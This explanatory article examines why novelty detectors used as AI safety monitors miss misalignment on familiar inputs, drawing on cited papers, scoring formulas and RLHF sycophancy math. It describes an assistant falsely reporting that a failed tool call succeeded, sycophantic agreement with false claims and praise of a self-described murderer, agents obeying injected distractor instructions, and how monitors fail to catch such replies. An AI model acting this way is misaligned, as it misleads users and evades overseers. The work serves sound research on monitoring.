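# Misalignment on familiar inputs, and what novelty detectors miss

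## Familiar inputs, misalignment and novelty detection

A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, is a program that scores how much an AI system's input or reply differs from a set of examples that developers treat as normal. Developers can run one alongside other monitors to try to catch failures that nobody foresaw. This approach assumes that AI systems fail on material unlike their training data. Some failures fit that assumption, but others occur on ordinary questions and routine tasks, where there is little novelty to detect.

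Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, give the example of an assistant that manages a to-do list by calling an outside program. In all the examples used to build the monitor, such calls succeed. This time the call returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that "buy groceries" is now on the list with a due date.

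A user might write that people use only a tenth of their brains, and the assistant might agree, even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. Both replies mislead the user, but only the failed tool call looks new. The belief about the brain is common on the web, and a friendly "yes" is a very ordinary reply for an assistant.

### How developers train and monitor a language model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train one. They first collect and filter a huge amount of material, much of it from the internet. During pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it predicts badly. The resulting base model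 has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text, but has no settled role.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the training reinforces the kind they prefer. Because people cannot read every reply, developers commonly train a reward model on these comparisons and use its scores to guide post-training. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the human judge by testing whether the answer matches the correct one or the code passes its tests. All of these methods reinforce whatever earns approval or passes the check, which is usually close to what developers want but sometimes differs from it.

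Developers build a larger system around the finished model, and this system may include a monitor. The monitor scores a conversation or the record of an agent's actions. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the reply or send the case to a person for review. The usual monitor is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. In the to-do list case, the guard model had learned from its examples that tool calls are safe, so it did not flag the lie. Feng and colleagues propose a novelty detector as a second defence, because the error message itself is unlike the training data.

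Recall is the share of real failures that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Feng and colleagues therefore choose the threshold *t* so that the score *S(x)* exceeds it for only 1% of harmless conversations of the familiar sort, then measure the share of unsafe conversations that exceed it. A situation like the failed tool call can seem plainly new to a person and still get an unremarkable score. With monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, the guard model alone had a recall of 0.6% on this type of deception, and the best combination with a novelty detector reached 2.7%.

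A false positive rate of 1% also produces many false alarms when a monitor covers millions of runs. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. At a rate of 1%, every ten million harmless runs would have produced 100,000 false alarms.

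### Misalignment and inability

Researchers use "alignment" in several senses. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that they often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as about the properties it should have. In one common usage, any untruthful or unhelpful output, including an honest error, shows a lack of alignment. A narrower sense is more useful for studying monitors, in which misalignment is behaviour that goes against what developers or users intend even though the system is able to do what they intend.

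*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives an early version of this definition. A model is "intent misaligned" if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and if it can both produce A and distinguish when users want A from when they want B. Codex met this definition, as it tended to write worse code than it could when a prompt contained subtle bugs. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap between what the models wrote and what they could write widened as they grew. This is because a model that predicts text is likely to continue flawed code with more flawed code. These prompts don't have to look strange, since small bugs are common in published code.

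Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. It defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against the developers' intent. "Knowingly" is meant broadly and covers any case where the reason for the harmful output lies within the system or its training process. Someone could then in principle predict the output from the model's internal activations, even if the model cannot put the reason into words. A mistake has a cause outside the system and its training. The paper's example is a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. More information or capability would prevent the joke, but would not fix a system that already has what it needs to do the right thing.

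The lie about the to-do list counts as misalignment on both accounts, because the error message was in the conversation and the assistant could have passed it on. Agreeing with the myth about the brain is harder to classify, because a model that had absorbed the myth from its training text would agree out of ignorance. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a paper on small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, addresses this problem by keeping only facts that a model judges correctly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) likewise describes a model echoing a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give, such as a user's belief that 18 − 12 = 5. The practical test is to ask the question again without the user's opinion and see whether the answer changes.

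Recent agents can also be capable without being well aligned. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents that encountered both cues that helped with the task and distractors, which were extra instructions the user had never given. In one example, the agents had to recover missing database records, and a distractor told them to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. All three agents used the cue, but only Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the distractor. Across the tests, GPT-5.5 had the highest capability and a comparatively low alignment score. The most common failure was to follow both the cue and the distractor, which is hard to attribute to a lack of skill.

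### Familiar to what?

Developers fit a novelty detector on reference data, which are examples the detector treats as normal. An input is familiar if it is likely given the reference data, so that its novelty score is low, and unfamiliar if it is unlikely. Familiar inputs are not necessarily easy, since a model can be unsure about a routine question and answer a bizarre one confidently. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise a popular family of detectors for treating a model's uncertainty as a measure of novelty.

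Whether an input counts as novel depends on which data it is compared with. The broadest reference is the pretraining text. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that these corpora are so large that it is difficult to say what a model has not seen, and very little would count as new by comparison. Post-training data are far narrower. Feng and colleagues argue that a model learns which behaviour is acceptable mainly in post-training, so it can err in a situation missing from that stage even if the web contains plenty of similar material. The monitor's own training set may be narrower still.

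Their benchmark depends on this distinction. Commercial guard models have already been trained on so many known failures that an outsider can hardly find a new one to test them on. The researchers therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted collection, including about 85,000 labelled conversations, and excluded seven kinds of failure from it. To check for leaks, they had a language model search samples of the training data for the property that defined each test set. It usually reported matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of those matches were false. So the seven kinds are new to the monitors, but some are not new to the pretrained models the monitors were built on.

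In a side experiment, Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations from the familiar test set into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. When they added a detector that measures distance in the model's internal activations, the combination flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, that figure fell to 7.6%, while average recall on the real failures stayed at 44.8%.

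A novelty detector treats anything in its reference data as normal. This is convenient for a developer who wants fewer false alarms, but risky because the data may include bad behaviour that nobody has noticed. If a company fits its detector on logs of everyday use, and those logs contain thousands of replies that agree with users who are wrong, the detector will treat the next such reply as familiar.

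### Input, reply and internal reason

An exchange can be unusual in its input, its reply, or the internal reason for the reply. Feng and colleagues separate unusual prompts from unusual replies in their test sets. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, are unusual inputs. In other sets, the prompts come from the same source as the training data and only the final reply differs from that data. In one of these conversations, a user claims to have murdered 13 people and asks whether the assistant is proud, and the assistant responds with effusive admiration. A detector that scored only the prompt would miss the unusual reply.

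In the example of the belief about the brain, neither the prompt nor the reply is unusual. The test examples in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* isolate this difficulty by pairing conversations. The user presses a true claim on the assistant in one and a false claim in the other, and the assistant's replies are byte-for-byte identical, for instance "Yes, that's right." Agreeing is correct in the first conversation and a failure in the second. A detector that scored only the reply would have to give both the same score, and the inputs differ only in whether the claim is true.

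Mechanistic anomaly detection is a separate method that looks for unusual internal reasons behind a model's output. The standard illustration is in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a research note from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group. A diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict the same picture of the diamond in place either because the diamond will stay there or because someone will tamper with the cameras. But a bad reason can also be common. For example, if training has rewarded agreement often enough, deferring to the user is the model's normal reason for saying yes.

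### Why researchers expected trouble on unfamiliar inputs

The simplest argument is that a company that sees its system misbehave in testing will normally fix the fault or delay the release, so if the system misbehaves after release, something has probably changed between testing and use. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can fail, because developers may notice a fault and leave it unfixed, or miss one because it is rare.

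Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, start from the observation that standard training methods shape behaviour fairly reliably on the kind of input used in training. The effects on other kinds of input are much harder to predict. When the researchers trained three models to be more cooperative, all three also became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

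The difficulty also has a logical cause. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) coins the word "saferous" for "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding afterwards. Every safe reply in the training data is also a saferous one, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which of the two the model has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes the problem in practice. The feedback in training is correct but fits more than one goal, and the difference between the right goal and the wrong one becomes visible only when circumstances change. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the far right during training, and agents learned to run right whether or not the coin was there.

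Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) explain in *Alignment via Generalization* that the classical guarantees of learning theory connect a model's results on sampled examples to its expected loss. For a trained model *h*, an input distribution *D* and a loss ℓ, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, the expected loss is E<sub>x∼D</sub>[ℓ(h, x)]. The sampled results and the expected loss must use the same *D* and the same ℓ, so the guarantee no longer holds if *D* changes. For example, a cow detector whose training images showed cows only on grass may fail to recognise a cow on sand.

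A novelty detector watches for changes in *D*, so it does not address a loss that was wrong from the beginning. The arguments above mostly assume that training produced the right behaviour on familiar inputs. Researchers speak of specification gaming when the reward or the training data favour something the designers did not want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls it very common, with examples across many types of AI system. It can appear without any shift in *D*. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that such a failure can persist even when the model has learned its objective perfectly, and give the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Many drivers roll through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop. The better the car imitates them, the more reliably it will roll through too, even at junctions just like the ones in its training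 data.

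## What a novelty score measures, and why it can miss a failure

A novelty detector reduces a whole conversation to one number. The number can measure how badly a language model predicts the text, how far the model's internal activations lie from their usual range, or how much several models disagree. Feng and colleagues tried all three kinds of score on conversations with AI assistants. All three are limited because unusual conversations are not necessarily the ones that go wrong.

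### Three scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token that the model was certain of has a surprisal of zero, and an unlikely token has a high one. For a text with tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>T</sub>, the mean surprisal is

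*S(y)* = −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *y*<sub><t</sub>),

where *y*<sub><t</sub> stands for everything before token *t*. Perplexity is the exponential of this mean, so it ranks texts in the same order. If a model gives each token in a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens every time. To get a novelty score, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to predict the safe conversations in their reference data, including the user's messages as well as the assistant's. They expected conversations of other kinds to have a higher perplexity.

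That expectation can fail even when the input is unfamiliar. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested a summarisation model trained on BBC News articles. Their score was the perplexity of the model's own summary, which is higher when the model gives the summary's words lower probability. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity reached only 0.424, worse than guessing. The model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", and a stock sentence like that can be easy to predict even though it is useless as a summary. Perplexity did better on text less like news, reaching 0.909 on informal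 stories from Reddit.

The second score uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. Ren and colleagues averaged the activations of the final layer over all tokens, which gave one vector *z* for each text. They then fitted a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the vectors from the reference data. If the Gaussian has mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, the Mahalanobis distance of a new text is

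*M(z)* = (*z* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − *μ*).

Some researchers take the square root of *M(z)*, which does not change the ranking. The matrix *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> rescales each direction by how much the reference data vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated directions have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A point 5 units from the mean along the wide direction scores (5/10)² = 0.25, while a point 5 units away along the narrow one scores 25. For a Gaussian, −log *p(z)* equals a constant plus half of *M(z)*, so a large distance means a low estimated density.

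Features that vary in all text can dominate a plain distance. Ren and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad sample of web pages. The difference shows whether a text is closer to the reference data than to text in general. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correction raised the AUROC of the input score from 0.651 to 0.828.

The third score compares the predictions of several models, known together as an ensemble. Entropy, written *H*, measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the possible labels. The disagreement within an ensemble is

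*I* = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction).

Suppose four classifiers label a conversation safe or unsafe. If all four give each label a probability of 50%, their predictions are uncertain but identical, so *I* is zero. If two give "safe" a probability of 100% and the other two give "unsafe" 100%, the average prediction is still 50%, but *I* is at its maximum. Researchers call this part of the uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from having too little data to determine which model is right. The remainder, the average of the separate entropies, is called aleatoric uncertainty and comes from ambiguity in the data.

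Feng and colleagues used a simpler version, training five guard models and taking the highest score so that any one model could raise an alarm. The models' scores were highly correlated, and the ensemble behaved much like a single guard model. Models trained on the same examples can easily miss the same failures.

### From a score to an alarm

The threshold *t*<sub>α</sub> follows from the false positive rate *α* that developers choose:

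*P*(*S(x)* > *t*<sub>α</sub> | *x* is familiar and safe) = *α*.

Feng and colleagues had 2,160 safe conversations for this purpose, so at their 1% rate the threshold is just below the roughly 22 highest scores.

This procedure requires no examples of failure, which is the main attraction of novelty detection. But without those examples, the threshold determines only how many harmless conversations the detector will flag, and the number of failures it catches depends on their scores.

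### Recall is the flag rate times the lift

A novelty score estimates *p(x)*, the probability of conversation *x* under the reference data. The risk depends on *P*(*F* | *x*), the probability of a failure *F* given that conversation, and even a perfect estimate of *p(x)* would not determine it. For example, a model can fail every time in a kind of conversation that occurs thousands of times a day.

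Bayes' rule connects the two through the flag:

*P*(flag | *F*) = *P*(flag) × *P*(*F* | flag) / *P*(*F*).

The left side is recall, and the right side is the flag rate times the lift. The flag rate, *P*(flag), is the share of all conversations that the detector flags. The lift is the remaining fraction, which is how many times as common failures are among flagged conversations as among all conversations. If failures are unrelated to the score, they are equally common in both groups, so the lift is 1 and recall equals the flag rate. A developer would get the same recall on average by picking the same number of conversations at random.

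If 20,000 of 1,000,000 familiar conversations are failures and a detector flags 10,000 of the 1,000,000, the failure rate is 2% and the flag rate is 1%.

| Lift | Failures flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (score unrelated to failure) | 200 | 9,800 | 1% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10% |
| 50 (every flag is a failure) | 10,000 | 0 | 50% |

With no lift, reviewers read 50 conversations for each failure they find, and they miss 19,800 failures. A tenfold lift would be a strong result for a detector that uses no information about failures, but it would still miss nine failures in ten. Even if every flag were correct, the detector would catch only half the failures, because there are 20,000 failures and only 10,000 flags. The lift cannot exceed one divided by the failure rate, which is 50 here.

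The lift can also fall below 1 when the failing replies are more typical of the reference data than the average reply, as a short, friendly "yes" may well be. With a lift of one half, the same 10,000 flags would contain only 100 failures, fewer than a random sample of that size would be expected to contain. Flagging more conversations catches more failures, but at a lift of 1 a developer would have to review half of all traffic to catch half of the failures.

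There is evidence that the lift often exceeds 1 when the failure is an ordinary error. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) fits a probability model to the features that a classifier extracts from its inputs, and finds that errors tend to occur where that model assigns a low probability. This held for ordinary test data as well as for deliberately altered and unfamiliar inputs. Some connection between novelty and error is expected, because an unusual example of a familiar class is harder to classify.

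The connection was much weaker in the summarisation experiments of Ren and colleagues, where people rated summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Among the familiar BBC articles, the corrected distance had a τ of 0.015 when computed from the article and 0.053 when computed from the summary. When the researchers pooled these articles with unfamiliar texts, the figures rose to 0.336 and 0.385. The distance helped identify which kinds of text the model summarised badly, but it was almost no help in finding the bad summaries of BBC articles. The raters saw only 100 examples from each dataset. In translation, where quality was measured automatically, the link on familiar inputs was somewhat stronger, at 0.147 for the input distance.

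### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

If the aim is to stop failures, researchers can measure that directly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose this for image classifiers. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

*D*<sub>f</sub> = {*x* : *f(x)* = *Ω(x)*},

where *Ω(x)* is the true answer. A perfect monitor would reject everything outside this set and accept everything inside it. The scope belongs to a particular model, so a second network that learned from the same images would need a different monitor. A perfect novelty detector, by contrast, would be the same for both.

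Their definition also avoids a dispute about where novelty begins. In one of their examples, a network classifies small photographs with 93.7% accuracy. As the researchers brighten the images in steps, accuracy falls to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the network still gets four out of five right, and no obvious rule determines whether the brightened images count as unfamiliar. It is much easier to establish whether the network gives the right answer.

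Guérin and colleagues used three standard image collections as the familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine showed objects from classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to make a network fail. Using two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

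They first simulated a flawless novelty detector, using their knowledge of where each image came from to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. In the scenarios with new classes, its median recall for the network's errors was below 93%, so in most of these cases it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. New classes are the easiest case for such a detector, because the network has no correct label to give and every rejection is justified. For altered images and adversarial attacks, recall was lower, and the detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

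The 7% figure depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images a test contains. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If half of all images show new classes, a perfect novelty detector misses about 5% of the errors. If only one image in a hundred shows a new class, the same detector misses 83% of the errors, because most of them are on familiar images. A benchmark with many unfamiliar images will therefore make novelty detection look more useful than it would be in a service where most requests are routine.

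Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, and the pairwise results differed depending on whether the monitors had to find unfamiliar images or errors. Outside-the-Box draws a box around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside. It clearly had the highest recall for errors, but the novelty results did not show this. A developer who relied on novelty benchmarks could easily choose the wrong monitor for catching errors.

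Later work on monitoring has adopted this standard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, likewise treats novelty as a rough proxy for error at best.

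Guérin and colleagues also suggest removing misclassified training images before fitting a monitor. Classifiers make mistakes even on their own training data, and one of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A monitor that uses all of those images as reference data treats the 127 as normal. Removing misclassified images first raised Outside-the-Box's average recall from 75% to 77%, while precision (the share of flagged images that were real errors) stayed at about 68%.

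For a language model, the same step would mean removing misaligned replies from the reference data. This would make sense, but it is harder to do because conversation logs lack the correct labels that make the 127 mistakes in an image collection easy to find by comparison. A developer who could identify every reply that wrongly agreed with a user would already have a monitor for that failure, and would hardly need the novelty detector to find it. Removing some of these replies may not help much if harmless replies with nearly the same wording remain.

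### What classifiers and density models measure

Li and colleagues make the more basic criticism that many novelty detectors do not measure novelty. These detectors reuse a classifier trained to tell a few classes apart. A classifier for cats and dogs only needs to learn features that separate cats from dogs. It may confidently label a picture of an aeroplane "dog" if the picture happens to contain one of those features. Because the prediction is confident and the features are typical, the detector then classifies the aeroplane as familiar.

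The criticism applies differently to distances and to uncertainty. A distance between features shows whether an input produces unusual features, but a new kind of input may not produce them. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A classifier's uncertainty shows whether its prediction is split between the labels it was trained on. In another small experiment, a network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, as confidently as it classified real trucks.

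Detection is also difficult because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others. Detection improved only slowly as models grew. Even with features from the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images had an error of over 5% on the hardest comparison.

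Ensembles have the same problem. As familiar data accumulate, the models converge and disagree less, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which got worse at detecting novelty as they gave it more training data. An assistant's most common requests have the most training data, so an ensemble is likely to agree about them whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

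In the extended version of their paper, Li and colleagues object that *p(x)* is not the probability that *x* is novel. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to *p*(*x* | novel) / *p(x)*, and the numerator depends on what the novel inputs look like, which cannot be determined from *p(x)*. This objection applies even to density-based scores such as perplexity, which seem to avoid the problems above because a density model learns *p(x)* itself, without labels.

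Suppose familiar data are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novel data follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so it flags both equally, although −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 is probably novel. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would detect novelty better, because its density falls as the numbers rise. The level of detail at which a model describes the data also matters. Suppose half of a set of pictures shows 10 breeds of cat and half shows 1,000 breeds of dog, with all breeds in each half equally common. A model of the breeds gives each dog breed one hundredth the probability of each cat breed, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

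Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute more of the failure to the models. Earlier researchers had found that density models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues argue that a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, because such pictures would never appear in the original collection. They think estimation error causes the high densities, and even a tiny error can be enough. If there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 novel ones, a model that wrongly assigns 1% of its total probability evenly to the novel images will rate each of them above every familiar image.

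The same paper proves that for practically any score, even one based on perfect knowledge of the familiar data, some other distribution produces exactly the same spread of scores. The detector therefore flags inputs from that distribution only at its false positive rate. For example, suppose the familiar data are points in a round cloud whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Moving each point onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre leaves its density score unchanged, even though the points now form a line.

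In terms of the earlier calculation, this is a lift of 1. The disagreement over density models matters for inputs that are new, such as house numbers among animals, but much less for misalignment on familiar inputs. If the failing conversations resemble those in the reference data, a more accurate density model will correctly give them a high probability.

### How a score loses a signal

Some failures leave an unusual trace that the score hides, and one cause is averaging. Feng and colleagues looked at the surprisal of individual tokens and found that perplexity works well when many tokens are unusual, as in replies full of flattery. When an assistant lies about a failed tool call, only a few tokens are unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes their effect. Suppose that 499 tokens have a surprisal of 2 each and one false word has a surprisal of 10, which corresponds to a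 probability of about 1 in 22,000. The mean rises from 2 to 2.016, which would be too small a change to distinguish from ordinary variation between conversations. The score can miss a short trigger in a long prompt for the same reason.

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* reports a similar effect in long documents, where averaging over all tokens obscures the few that matter for understanding. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a broad class of language models. They measured a model's surprisal at the correct answer when its task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. If the model can copy some endlessly long string with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly, and as these get longer, its mean surprisal at the correct copy approaches zero.

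The researchers tested this with a string of zeros and an otherwise identical string ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the model's chance of copying the final one fell sharply, while the mean surprisals of the two strings grew closer. This happened in a small model trained for the task and in Google's Gemma 3 4B, though the Gemma results were noisier. Veličković and colleagues attribute the result mainly to averaging, since one wrong digit contributes less to the mean as the string gets longer.

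A monitor could instead look at the most surprising tokens in a conversation. That would make a single odd word easier to find, but rare names and technical terms would also trigger the monitor. It would still miss the error when an assistant wrongly replies "Yes, that's right", because none of those words is surprising.

The other cause is the network's features. A network keeps the distinctions that helped it during training and may merge the rest, as the network that had never learned about dogs merged them with cats. Feng and colleagues saw signs of this in a guard model built on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B. They reduced its activations to the few directions with the most variation and plotted the conversations. The familiar ones lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Extremely sycophantic replies, and replies in which the assistant tried to control the user, fell along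 the same line. Adding the Mahalanobis distance improved detection of these replies less than it did for failures further from the line, such as insecure code.

A plot of a few directions cannot prove that the distinction is missing from all the others. But it fits Feng and colleagues' explanation that a model's representations can collapse distinctions its training did not require. If a guard model learned to separate polite answers from harmful ones, little in its training would lead it to represent whether a polite answer is true. If two conversations have the same activations, any distance computed from those activations will be the same for both.

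### When uncertainty helps on familiar inputs

Uncertainty scores have an advantage here because they can be high even on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues examined photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that show several objects and so have several reasonable labels. Classifiers were much more uncertain about these than about other familiar images, and their uncertainty could hardly distinguish them from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of around 0.6. High uncertainty on these photographs is a false alarm for a novelty detector, but it could be useful by the standard of Guérin and colleagues, since a classifier that is uncertain between two labels is more likely to pick the wrong one.

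The summarisation experiment supports this. On the familiar BBC articles, where the distance scores were nearly useless, perplexity correlated modestly with human ratings of quality (τ = 0.256), which could help a monitor somewhat on familiar inputs. Perplexity was less informative on unfamiliar text, with a τ of 0.068 on one set of casual dialogues. Ren and colleagues therefore combined the two scores, using distance to detect unfamiliar text and perplexity to judge the output.

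How far this extends to misalignment depends on why the reply is wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* presents a method that samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary. The method targets arbitrary errors, meaning ones that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. The paper distinguishes such errors from those a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception, and from "lies" in pursuit of a reward.

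Uncertainty can help reveal a problem when a familiar request is ambiguous, when the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or when training has left the model producing both good and bad replies. It helps much less once training has made the bad reply consistent. Suppose a monitor samples 20 replies to a user who repeats a myth about the brain. If 12 replies agree with the user and 8 correct them, the split is a reason to look more closely. If all 20 agree, the measured uncertainty is zero, just as it would be if the user had been right.

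## Sycophancy and other faults that the training signal rewards

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's view, or flattering the user, at the expense of truth or sound judgement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can reward it, because the people who rate an assistant's replies may prefer replies that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how such a preference becomes part of the reward and then part of the assistant's behaviour.

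### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually fit a reward model *r* to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. For two replies *y* and *y′* to the same prompt *x*, the difference between their scores determines how often the first should win:

*P*(*y* beats *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*x*,*y*) − *r*(*x*,*y′*))</sup>).

Two replies with equal scores should each be chosen half the time, and a reply that scores 1 unit higher than the other should be chosen 73% of the time. The scores are fitted to raters' choices, so a reply that raters choose 73% of the time ends up scoring 1 unit higher, whatever their reason for choosing it.

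Now take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Some replies agree with the user (*A* = 1) and others correct the user (*A* = 0). Only a comparison between an agreeing reply *y*<sub>1</sub> and a correcting reply *y*<sub>0</sub> can reveal whether raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore average the log-odds over these mixed pairs, which gives the mixed-pair bias statistic:

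*B(x)* = average of log [*P*(*y*<sub>1</sub> beats *y*<sub>0</sub>) / *P*(*y*<sub>0</sub> beats *y*<sub>1</sub>)].

The mean reward gap, Δ(*x*), is the average reward of agreeing replies minus the average reward of correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, the raters' bias toward agreement, *B(x)*, produces a reward gap of the same size. If the formula fits only approximately, the gap is still positive as long as the bias is large compared with the error.

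The reward can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is bad enough to win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of agreement winning is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction on average.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shared misconceptions should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than using independent raters, but they do not test it.

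### From a reward to a habit

In the next stage, developers train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. A number *β*, the optimisation strength, sets the balance between the two aims. The ideal solution is

*π*<sub>β</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *π*<sub>base</sub>(*y* | *x*) e<sup>*βr*(*x*,*y*)</sup> / *Z(x)*,

where *π*<sub>base</sub> gives the probabilities before this stage and *Z(x)* makes the new ones add up to 1. Each reply's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

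Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing reply earns 1 unit more reward than every correcting one, and *β* is 1. Agreement then has a weight of 0.30 × e ≈ 0.815 and correction a weight of 0.70, so agreement rises to 0.815 / 1.515, or about 54%. Strong optimisation can produce the same shift from a weaker bias. If raters choose the agreeing reply only 55% of the time, the reward gap is 0.2 units, but an optimisation strength of 5 again brings agreement to 54%.

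The covariance theorem extends this to any measurable feature *g* of a reply:

(average of *g* after training) − (average of *g* before) = Cov<sub>base</sub>(*g*, e<sup>*βr*</sup>) / *Z(x)*.

If replies with more of a feature tend to have a larger reward factor, the covariance between the two is positive and training makes the feature more common. The feature could be agreement, length or a favourite word, and this happens even if nobody meant to reward it.

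In the binary case, where a reply either has the feature or lacks it, the right-hand side becomes

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) / *Z(x)*.

Here *p* is the share of replies with the feature before training, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the average values of e<sup>*βr*</sup> among replies with and without it. In the example, the rise is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.718 / 1.515 ≈ 0.24, from 30% to 54%. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the base model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward raises agreement to 2.7%. The risk is greater for questions where the model was already divided.

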